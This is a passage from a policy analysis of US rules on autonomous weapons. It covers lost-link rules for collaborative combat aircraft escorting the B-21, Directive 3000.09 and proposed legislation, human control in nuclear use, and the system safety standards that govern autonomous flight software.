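| Abort | When the drone is damaged or short of fuel | The aircraft may be lost, and the wreckage may hit people or reach the enemy |

Loitering works poorly beside a bomber, although it seems cautious, because a drone that circles for ten minutes may not have the fuel to catch up. Returning lets an enemy send the escorts home by jamming the link. It also requires the drone to know where home is, and if the Iranian engineer's account is right, false GPS positions misled the RQ-170 about that.

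The instructions an aircraft follows after losing contact can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact with its operators in Maryland, and a software fault kept it from following its return procedure. It flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before the operators regained control. In September 2009 the Air Force lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan and sent a fighter to shoot it down before it could leave the country. Russia also seems to have lost control of an uncrewed S-70 over Ukraine in 2024 and sent a fighter to shoot it down. Trevithick and Altman assume that crewed chase planes accompanied the CCAs on the December flight to Florida. A bomber crew deep in enemy airspace would have no chase plane and would have to give away its own position to stop a stray escort.

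Radio silence also makes it harder for a drone to recognise a lost link. An ordinary drone can do so because regular messages stop arriving, but if a bomber deliberately sends none for an hour, the drone cannot tell whether the crew is silent, jammed or dead. A timetable would avoid this problem. For instance, the drone might carry on until 02:40 and turn back if it had received no coded burst by then. The crew would know the same timetable, so they could predict where the drone was without contacting it. The rule could also change along the route, so that the drone would turn back if it were over the ocean but continue if it were close to the target.

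Drones need a separate rule for using weapons when they hear nothing from the crew. If they must hold fire, as the Air Force's July promise implies, an enemy can keep the escorts from firing by jamming their communications. If they may fire within limits set earlier, they can attack despite the jamming, but the crew can't call off the attack. An escort with standing permission to destroy any radar in a certain area would attack one even after the crew had learned that it belonged to a civilian airport.

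## Which rules require human judgment over conventional weapons?

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but that judgment can come well before the weapon fires. American rules therefore do not always require a human in the loop, although many people believe they do. For example, Pentagon policy would allow the Air Force to give an escort standing permission to attack any radar in an area, provided that senior officials had approved the weapon beforehand.

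The Air Force's July promise that its CCAs won't use weapons autonomously is therefore stricter than the directive, and the Air Force could withdraw it without changing Pentagon policy.

### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Its software may do almost everything else, including finding possible targets, ranking the selected ones, choosing when to fire and steering the weapon to impact.

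An autonomous weapon can select its own targets once switched on. It is also "operator-supervised", or roughly "human on the loop", if a person can stop an attack before the weapon does unacceptable damage.

A "specific target group" has to be a particular set of targets, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a type of aircraft. A CCA is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon if a pilot selects four fighters on a display and lets it decide which to shoot first, but as an autonomous weapon if the pilot tells it to shoot any fighter of that type.

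The definitions overlap because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what its designers intend. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous purely because of policy, although they could operate autonomously. Its example is the Altius, a drone from Anduril, which also makes one of the two CCAs. Anduril has marketed the Altius as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. New orders could move such a weapon from one category to the other without any change to its hardware.

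### What counts as "appropriate"

The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", applies to both commanders and operators, but the directive never defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's surroundings.

The rule mentions commanders, so human judgment includes a commander's decision about where an escort may search, for how long and for what kind of target, even if the escort fires an hour later with nobody watching. That might be appropriate over empty sea but not under an airline route.

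Under the firmer requirements, a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, or else stop or request more instructions. Its controls must show which actions operators have to take and which the system will take, and give operators a clear way to switch functions off. The people who use it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* says these requirements are meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, which is a different aim from having a person approve each shot.

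### Testing and senior review

Both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The directive's definition of failure includes the effects of jamming, false signals, decoys and lost communications, so an escort that attacks the wrong aircraft because an enemy deceived it counts as a weapon failure. Testers must also check that later software changes haven't weakened critical safety features. The standard is an acceptable risk of unintended attacks rather than zero risk, which only a weapon that never fired could achieve.

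Autonomous weapons also need a "senior review" before formal development and another before fielding. Three officials must approve the weapon each time: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and either the under secretary for research (before development) or the under secretary for acquisition (before fielding). They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

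The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against urgent or overwhelming attacks, and select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets to defend uncrewed vehicles;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would seem to include jamming a radar.

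Unarmed aircraft fall outside the directive altogether, so it has no bearing on when an unarmed scout may turn on its radar.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". As written, the waiver doesn't cover the testing duties, which are in a different part of the directive.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This could matter for CCAs because the Air Force wants to update their mission software often and be able to swap one company's program for another's. If officials approved a CCA to select targets with Anduril's software, switching to Shield AI's might well require a new approval. The directive doesn't specify how large a change must be to require a new review, and a series of small updates could add up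 to a large change.

Little is public about how the Pentagon has applied the review. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of emerging capabilities policy, said the directive banned no particular weapon and did not cover experimental work, which at the time included the CCA. The CCA has since gone into production. But the department has said little about specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, so outsiders can't tell whether officials reviewed the CCA or classed it as semi-autonomous.

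### A CCA attacks a target its pilot selected

Suppose a bomber pilot selects an approaching fighter and orders a CCA to attack it. The CCA chooses its path, waits for a good shot and fires. This use is semi-autonomous, so the CCA needs senior review only if it also has an autonomous mode for other missions, because the directive requires the review for weapons that have both modes.

An AIM-120 missile switches on its own radar for the last part of its flight and homes in on what it finds. The directive treats such missiles as semi-autonomous when crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected target. A pilot who fires one into crowded airspace may not meet that condition, even after selecting the right aircraft.

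Selections also go out of date. If the pilot selects a flight of four fighters and they scatter at 900 km an hour, two flying in opposite directions could be 60 km apart after two minutes. Just Security raises the same problem with a tank formation that breaks up before a drone swarm arrives, and finds it uncertain whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one. A sensible reading is that the selection still holds if the CCA has tracked all four fighters continuously. If it has lost them and is looking for aircraft that resemble them, the software is selecting the targets. The directive doesn't address either situation.

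### A CCA chooses among targets in an approved area

If a commander approves an area, a type of target and a twenty-minute window, and the CCA picks what to attack, the CCA is an autonomous weapon and needs both rounds of senior review, unless one of the exemptions for defence applies. The crew can call off the attack, which makes the weapon operator-supervised but doesn't exempt it. Israel has had an autonomous weapon since the early 1990s, the Harpy drone, which finds and attacks radars by itself.

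An escort's job is defence, which makes it hard to tell which of its attacks are exempt. The exemption for crewed platforms fits well if a supervised CCA automatically shoots down missiles already flying at a crewed bomber, and the 2023 directive extends it to networked defences. It is less clear whether the exemption covers attacking an enemy fighter 100 km away that hasn't fired. The exemption covers "local defense" against attempted attacks, but doesn't define how near or imminent they must be. It also covers only materiel, and a fighter has a pilot.

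The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser, because it doesn't require the defence to be local or the attack to be urgent. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that a lot depends on the word "defending", because almost any attack by a drone in enemy territory could be presented as self-defence. On that reading, a supervised CCA could attack every radar that might guide a missile towards it without needing senior review. This seems too generous for an aircraft whose mission is to destroy radars, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

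### A bomber defends itself automatically

The Air Force has not announced an automatic defensive weapon for the B-21. If a bomber could automatically launch small interceptors at incoming missiles, there would be little time to ask the crew, since a missile averaging one kilometre a second covers 30 km in half a minute. The system would need senior review unless the crew could stop it, because the exemption for crewed platforms covers only operator-supervised systems. If the bomber also fired automatically at fighters, it would raise the same questions about imminence and materiel as an escort.

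A bomber without a crew could not use the exemption for platforms with people aboard, so it would have to rely on the looser one for uncrewed vehicles. The policy could therefore give an uncrewed bomber more freedom to defend itself than a crewed one, which is odd for an aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons.

An operator would still need to be able to intervene, and on a flight without a radio link nobody could. But an operator-supervised weapon is defined by what its design allows, so a weapon might still qualify after its link fails. Breaking Defense read the 2023 rule on networked defence this way, and noted that the weapon could save lives if an enemy had jammed the network, or kill people if it fired in error. A revised directive ought to settle this, because planners expect to lose communications on a bomber mission.

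### The revision that President Trump ordered

The Pentagon has had an opportunity to settle the question. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

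The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and argues that competitors are deploying autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. But it also calls for testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor and correct a system. It doesn't order weaker safeguards, and its effect depends largely on which barriers the Pentagon considers unnecessary.

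The argument for speed is most convincing for software. If an enemy changes how its radars behave, a CCA may need new software within days, and two rounds of approval could keep it on the ground. There is less evidence that the review has delayed weapons. No weapon had needed the review by 2019, and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense in 2023 expected the new flowchart and working group to make approval easier. Some developers may have avoided autonomous designs to escape the review, which would be a drawback that public records wouldn't show.

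A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). An ally might respond by withdrawing American basing or overflight rights, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an incident by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that danger and how it would prevent friendly fire.

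Gallego's point about bases applies strongly to bomber escorts. CCAs have too little range to fly from the United States with a B-21, so one mistaken attack in an allied country could leave the bomber without escorts for the rest of a war. However, Gallego wrote before any revision existed, and his letter contains no evidence that the Pentagon planned to cut tests.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Officials could approve weapons faster without reducing testing, and for a weapon that flies beside crewed aircraft, this seems a much better way to save time than cutting tests. But officials outside the programme also use the senior review to check that the tests were good enough, so it would be risky for the Pentagon to shorten it unless someone else makes that check.

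### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report what it does. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, with the first report due by the end of 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last.

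The notification law applies to any later version of the directive, but it covers waivers, not exemptions. If a revision exempted more weapons from review, the Pentagon would need fewer waivers and Congress would receive fewer notices. Congress also learns of a waiver only after the Pentagon has issued it, and a delay of up to 30 days could matter in a war.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June 2026, would close this gap by writing the review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the draft's other main requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene in or end its attack. The weapon would need fail-safes that allow manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have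 to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also bar autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

For CCAs, the records and the incident repository seem the most useful additions. After a wrong attack, investigators could see whether the pilot or the software had selected the target. Reports of near misses would also give testers evidence from real flights, if units reported them honestly.

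Requirements for supervision and manual control would be harder to apply. Anduril didn't design its CCA for remote piloting, so "manual control" would have to mean some lesser form of control, such as taking back the choice of targets. An escort under radio silence could meet a rule that its design allow supervision, but not a rule that someone supervise it throughout the mission.

The committee would give the Pentagon's operational test office the job of checking test results, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Stronger testing duties won't make escorts safer if the office lacks the staff to check the results.

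Other proposals have tried to define the standard of human judgment. One bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) sorts weapons into two levels, based on whether a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or a moderate to high risk. Any armed CCA would presumably be in the higher level whether its pilot or its software selected the target, so the levels wouldn't capture the most important distinction. In the House, Rep. Barrett of Michigan offered an amendment, *Limitations on use of artificial intelligence by Department of Defense*, to prohibit offensive lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would give the phrase the force of law but leave it just as vague.

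Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include a section on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, but none of their section headings matches the Senate framework. Negotiators may still have kept the framework, because general rules on weapons could be elsewhere in the bill. Barrett's amendment, for instance, was meant for Title X.

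### Who would answer for the aircraft

The directive makes the Secretary of the Air Force responsible for designing and testing the service's autonomous weapons, training their operators and submitting the weapons for review. Commanders may use the weapons in war only for the purposes officials approved.

A new headquarters could complicate this. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants it to begin work by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a Pentagon memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

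Special Operations Command buys some of its own equipment, and the directive already gives its head the same duties as a service secretary. The Pentagon could give the head of the new command those duties too. A Senate staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the committee's version of the command would have some authority over testing and limited authority over buying. One headquarters might then be ordered to field uncrewed systems quickly while also helping to decide whether they are ready. The plans focus on cheap, mass-produced drones, so CCAs may well stay with the Air Force. If they move, the Pentagon will need to decide whether the Air Force or the new command submits them for review and investigates when one attacks the wrong target.

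### The talks at the United Nations

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and an expert group was still negotiating draft text in 2025. The United Nations had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security reported in July that the talks had made modest progress but not met their main goals, partly because governments disagree about which weapons the term covers. The law of war still applies, including to a CCA that selects its own targets.

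## Which steps in nuclear use are reserved for people?

American policy on conventional weapons lets a commander exercise judgment an hour or more before a weapon fires. The procedure for using nuclear weapons is stricter and requires people to act several times between the president's decision and the explosion. Software already does much of the work between those actions, and the published rules cover that work far less thoroughly than the president's decision.

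### From the president to the bomb bay

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Neither military advisers nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer on nuclear command and control. The president proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries, and they pass on his order.

The order goes out as an emergency action message, a short coded text that several radio and satellite systems carry in case an enemy has destroyed some of them. A bomber crew could receive it on the ground or in the air. The United States took its bombers off round-the-clock nuclear alert in 1991, so ground crews would normally have to load the weapons first.

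The crew authenticates the message by checking it against secret codes. A match shows that the order came from someone with the authority to send it, but the crew has almost no way to find out whether the order was wise or the warning behind it was true.

The weapon is still locked. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* (2020), a public guide to the arsenal, describes the permissive action link, a device that prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Higher headquarters controls the code, so a crew can't decide on its own to use the weapon.

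The crew must also consent by signaling through the cockpit controls that they intend to use the weapon. Because a short circuit could supply an ordinary electric current, modern American weapons require a particular pattern of pulses that a fault is very unlikely to produce. After the crew releases a bomb, its own sensors must detect the conditions of a real drop before it can arm. Automation has been part of the nuclear chain for decades, mostly to prevent unintended explosions.

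Headquarters can recall the bomber with another coded message until the weapons are released. The crew has to authenticate that message too, since a fake recall would be an easy way to stop an attack.

### Positive control and the two-person concept

Positive control is the principle that nuclear forces act only on a valid order and stop without one. Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers during the Cold War, applied it from the late 1950s. Its bombers could take off and head towards their targets on warning of an attack, so that Soviet missiles wouldn't destroy them on the ground. Each crew had a set point at which to turn back and fly home if it had received no further order.

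This protects against a lost link only until the order arrives. If an enemy jams the radio before then, the attack stops. Once the crew has a valid order, it is supposed to carry on if it hears nothing more, and the same jamming blocks a recall. If a bomber flying at 900 km an hour receives its order 4,500 km from the target, the president has five hours to recall it, but only if a message can still get through.

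The two-person concept guards against error or misconduct by the people who handle nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or certain critical components, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. On American bombers, the controls for nuclear weapons have traditionally been divided between crew members for the same reason.

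Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a thousand would misuse a weapon. If the Air Force pairs people at random, both members would be willing to misuse it in only about one pair in a million. This calculation assumes that the two people fail independently. A second pilot adds little safety if both pilots read the same false position on the same display.

The two-person concept doesn't always require two people in the aircraft. The Air Force has certified the F-35A, a single-seat fighter, to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb. In 1960, members of Congress visiting bases in Europe were worried to find nuclear-armed fighters on alert with a lone pilot in the cockpit. Their visit helped bring about the permissive action link, a lock that partly replaces the second person. So the two-person concept doesn't determine whether a bomber needs a crew. It also doesn't explain why the B-21 has two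 pilots, since one pilot and one weapons officer would also satisfy it.

### "Positive human actions"

Congress first legislated on AI and nuclear weapons in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three ways this could happen: AI could affect how weapon systems function, affect how crews validate messages from command authorities, or weaken the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

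A positive action is something a person does, rather than a failure to object. This rules out software that would launch unless an officer vetoed it within a minute. "Actions" is plural and "execution" comes after the president's decision, so it seems that someone further down the chain must act as well as the president.

The section doesn't specify who that person is or where they must be. A missile officer who turns a key in an underground capsule takes a positive action, even though the missile then flies itself. By the same reasoning, an operator in Nebraska who sent a coded release command to an uncrewed bomber would also be taking a positive action.

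The provision is also weaker than some descriptions suggest. AGORA's summary lists it as a requirement, but the text uses "should not" instead of the binding "shall not", and it contains no penalty, reporting duty or definition of a positive action. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, called it the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command and control. It was the first law on the subject, but an executive policy already existed.

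That policy was in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The Pentagon promised to keep "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, according to the text quoted by techyes. This goes further than Section 1638 because "informing" covers the warnings and intelligence that reach the president, and ending nuclear use covers recall. But the review doesn't define "critical", and a later administration can replace the policy without asking Congress.

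### The bills of 2026

Several members of Congress have since tried to turn the principle into a prohibition. In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties proposed barring federal funding for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". Senator Elissa Slotkin's March 2026 bill would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), a press release from her office.

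The proposal that has gone furthest is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association reported that it is mostly based on a Democratic bill that the committee's Republican majority accepted. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would bar the defence secretary from using autonomy or AI for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", unless another law allowed it.

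The bill defines autonomy broadly enough to include any automatic action, so a ban on using it for detonation itself would outlaw the fuze in every bomb. Limiting the ban to the decision to detonate avoids this and allows software to do almost everything that follows a human decision, such as flying the aircraft, choosing its path and running the release sequence. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described the measure as essentially banning the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, which is broader than the text.

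Other parts of the section could weaken the ban. One part limits the section's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting. A program that analysed radar warnings and recommended a nuclear launch might fit neither category, and lawyers could argue about whether a prohibition counts as a "requirement". Another part provides that nothing in the section should prevent the rapid deployment of AI in a crisis or war, which is when a president would be most likely to consider nuclear use. The same part describes the whole section as "temporary in nature" until the technology matures, which may be reasonable for testing rules but is strange for a nuclear ban. Congress could avoid these arguments by giving the ban its own section.

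Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June, would go further. According to *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), a press release from her office, it would prohibit using AI to select nuclear targets or to "execute the launch" of a nuclear weapon. The committee left out the ban on selecting targets.

For a bomber, targeting may matter more than launch. Suppose a crew has orders to destroy a mobile missile launcher, but the launcher moves. If software finds a vehicle 40 km away that it classifies as the same launcher, and the crew agrees to attack it, people have made every decision that the committee's ban reserves for them. Gillibrand's bill would bar the software from selecting the new target, but whether the bill covers this case largely depends on whether proposing a target counts as selecting one. The bill's word "execute" could also rule out an uncrewed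 bomber that released a nuclear weapon by itself on a president's order, which the committee's wording might allow.

Gillibrand would also require written approval from an undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before the Pentagon used AI in nuclear command and control. The Pentagon would have to tell the defence committees 15 days before such a use, or in some circumstances within 48 hours afterwards, as Defense One (2026) reported. It would have to identify the person or chain of people accountable for that use.

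González, a defender of the legislation quoted by Responsible Statecraft, called it "misleading" to suggest that it would prohibit the military's use of AI. That seems fair for command and control, where an official who favours AI could approve its use. It is less fair for targeting and launch, where the press release describes an "absolute prohibition".

Whether the Senate ban becomes law depends on the final defence bill of 8 December. The section headings in the procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives text do not mention nuclear launch, but this does not show whether the House text has a similar ban, because the Senate put its own in a much later title.

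### Promises between governments

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the leaders of the United States and China, and it was useful because China had previously been reluctant to discuss the subject. But it covers only that decision, and neither government offered the other a way to verify compliance. Governments can use satellites to count bombers and missile silos, but not to see what the software in a command post does.

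The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise at a 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use, which is close to the wording of the American review.

In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution urging nuclear-armed states to declare that command systems using AI would stay under human control and would not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. More than a hundred countries voted for it, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. The United States had already made much the same promise in its own words, so its vote isn't evidence that it wants to automate launch. The vote does suggest that the states with the most warheads would rather word such promises themselves.

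### What the crew sees before it consents

Nearly all of these rules apply to the decision to use a weapon and the actions that carry it out. They apply much less to the software that shows a crew its position, the threats it faces and the route to fly.

A position error is the clearest example of how a nuclear strike can go wrong even when people do everything the rules reserve for them. In the earlier example, a false fix left a bomber 5 km from where its computer placed it, with a stated uncertainty of only 100 metres. The B61-12's guided tail reportedly steers by inertial navigation from a starting position that the aircraft supplies. If that position is 5 km wrong, the bomb can steer perfectly and still explode 5 km from its target. This can happen even if the president made the decision, the crew authenticated the order and both pilots consented.

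Threat warnings can change what a crew does without changing its orders. If software wrongly reports that a radar is tracking the bomber, the crew may fire a missile at the radar, abandon the mission or turn across a neutral country. A detour can also interfere with recall, because mountains that hide a low-flying bomber from radar can block its satellite link. A recall message sent while the link is blocked may not get through. A route planner that counts only fuel, delay and detection risk would still rate this route as good because it ignores the lost link.

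Escorts are a problem because different rules apply to them. A CCA might destroy a radar under conventional permissions while the bomber behind it was still waiting for a nuclear order. Software would then have started the shooting, even though the nuclear decision was reserved for the president.

Someone could argue that the existing rules cover navigation, either because a false position compromises the "functionality of weapons systems" under Section 1638 or because navigation is "critical" to executing the president's decision. But "human in the loop" is a poor fit for navigation, because no pilot can approve each of the many calculations a navigation computer makes every second. A person can, however, check the result against an independent source.

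A more useful provision in the Senate draft would require autonomous weapons to give operators enough information about their status and "decision logic" to understand what the weapons are doing. But it wouldn't apply to a crewed bomber whose pilots select every target, because that isn't an autonomous weapon. The draft also exempts unarmed platforms from its oversight rules, including an unarmed scout that supplied the bomber's information about the defences. Section 1638 encourages the use of AI in early warning and planning, though it calls for "particular care".

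Rules for nuclear missions could fill much of this gap without mentioning AI. The Air Force could require that two independent position sources agree before the crew consents, that a pilot approve any detour across a border, and that the route preserve the chance to receive a recall. It could also require escorts on a nuclear mission to hold fire unless a person orders each attack. Such rules may already exist in classified procedures.

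### Must a nuclear bomber have a crew?

None of the American texts above plainly requires people aboard a nuclear bomber, although Gillibrand's bill comes close. The Air Force has shown little interest in flying one without a crew. Before the B-21 had a name, a senior defence official told *Popular Science* that he didn't expect drones to operate in the contested airspace where a nuclear bomber might fly. He also said in *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?* that aircraft with pilots aboard land where their pilots want them to.

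A crew can respond better than software to circumstances that nobody planned for. Pilots who hear ordinary civilian broadcasts from a country that is supposedly at war, or see its cities fully lit, can ask for confirmation. Software would do so only if someone had thought to program it. Supporters of a crew often begin with recall, but that argument is weaker than it looks because headquarters can also recall an uncrewed bomber by radio. If the link fails after a valid order, a crew has orders to continue, just as software would.

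The chance that someone will refuse an order is a better argument for keeping people in the chain, though a limited one. Officers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, and each additional person is another chance for someone to object. But the Air Force trains bomber crews to carry out authentic orders, and a crew in flight knows far less about the reasons for an attack than the people who ordered it. A crew is much more likely to catch a garbled message or a wrong target than to refuse a president's order, but catching those errors is still valuable when the weapon is nuclear.

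The last argument is about custody, or who has charge of the weapon during the flight. If an engine fails, a crew can choose a friendly airfield, avoid cities and report where the weapon is. An enemy that deceived an uncrewed bomber, as Iran said it deceived the RQ-170, might capture a nuclear weapon along with the aircraft.

Crews have a mixed record of keeping nuclear weapons safe, however. In 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain and dropped four hydrogen bombs, two of which scattered plutonium. Two years later a cabin fire forced another crew to bail out near Thule in Greenland, and their B-52 crashed with four bombs aboard. In 2007 a crew flew six cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing they carried nuclear warheads, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing.

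The most common objection to requiring a crew is that missiles already carry nuclear warheads without one. Bombers themselves launch such missiles. The Air Force says the B-52's cruise missile has a range of more than 1,500 miles and a speed of about 550 miles an hour, so nearly three hours can pass between the crew's last action and the explosion.

| Weapon | Last human action | Time until the explosion | When people can still stop it |
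|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb from a crewed bomber | The crew releases it | About a minute from high altitude | Until release |
| Cruise missile from a B-52 | The crew launches it | Up to nearly three hours | Until launch |
| Minuteman III ballistic missile | Launch officers turn their keys | About half an hour | Until launch |
| Bomb from an uncrewed bomber | An operator sends the final order | A minute to many hours, depending on the link | While the link works |

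Few people consider long-range cruise missiles uncontrolled, because the crew decides to use the missile before launching it. Yet a long-range cruise missile flies for longer after launch than a Minuteman III, so it would be further from meeting a standard that required a person to act shortly before the explosion. An uncrewed bomber that took off only after a final order would be much like a cruise missile, except that it would be larger and could return afterwards.

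Bombers are useful partly because they can take off before anyone has decided to use a nuclear weapon. A president can send them up to protect them from attack or to show resolve, and then bring them back, whereas a launched missile doesn't return. An uncrewed bomber on such a mission would patrol with a live nuclear weapon that nobody had ordered it to use, and then have to land with it. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, would raise a similar worry if it ever patrolled with its warhead.

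The risk of losing a bomber grows with time in the air. Suppose the Air Force keeps ten armed bombers aloft for 30 days in a crisis, for a total of 7,200 flight hours. At one loss per 100,000 hours, the chance of losing at least one bomber with its weapon is about 7%. If uncrewed bombers crashed three times as often, the chance would be about 19%. These loss rates are illustrative, but even a 7% chance is uncomfortable. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air after the Thule crash, and all of those bombers had crews.

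The comparison with missiles therefore shows that a nuclear weapon can fly without a crew and still be under human control if people have already decided to use it. It doesn't justify putting software in charge of the weapon while they are still deciding. For missions after that decision, the Air Force already has cruise missiles, which are far cheaper to lose than a B-21, so it would give up little by requiring a crew whenever a B-21 carries nuclear weapons.

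## How can autonomous flight functions be shown to be safe?

Whether the Air Force could trust an uncrewed bomber with weapons depends partly on how often it would crash, which nobody can measure until the aircraft has flown for years. Safety engineers therefore must rely on other evidence. They list what could go wrong, check the software against written requirements, test it, and add a simpler system that can take over if the software malfunctions. A nuclear role also requires a separate certification.

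These methods suit conventional flight software but are a poor fit for software that learned its behaviour by trial and error, including some of the programs that now fly fighters in tests.

### Rating the hazards

The US military decides for itself whether its aircraft are airworthy, meaning safe to fly within stated limits. It judges hazards by MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The current edition, *Standard Practice System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2023), is a light revision. In *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Hales (2023) states that the revision's main purpose was to add the risk of harm to civilians, and lists no change to the tables that rate risk.

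Engineers give each hazard a severity and a probability. The worst severity, "catastrophic", covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A table converts each pair into a risk level. A catastrophic hazard with a "remote" probability is a serious risk, and even an improbable one is a medium risk, so engineers can get below medium only by eliminating the hazard. Someone with the right authority must formally accept any remaining risk before people or equipment are exposed to it.

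The severity categories fit crashes better than a bomber's other hazards. A CCA crash in empty desert counts as catastrophic because the aircraft costs well over $10 million, and a B-21 crash with two people aboard is in the same category. But a B-21 that strays over a border, alarms a nuclear power and flies home undamaged has caused none of the listed kinds of harm. A programme can get its own severity definitions approved, so the B-21's may include such a case, but the Air Force has not published them.

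Software needs different treatment. Engineers can measure how fast metal fatigues, but they have no failure history for a new program. The standard therefore looks at how much control the software has, as well as how bad the result could be. The bomber examples in this table are illustrative:

| Software control category | What the software does | Possible example | Work required for a catastrophic hazard |
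|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no reliable way for anything else to step in | Keeping a tailless bomber stable | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | Flying a detour under a terrain monitor | The same |
| 3. Redundant, fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Preparing a weapon for release | The same, without the code analysis |
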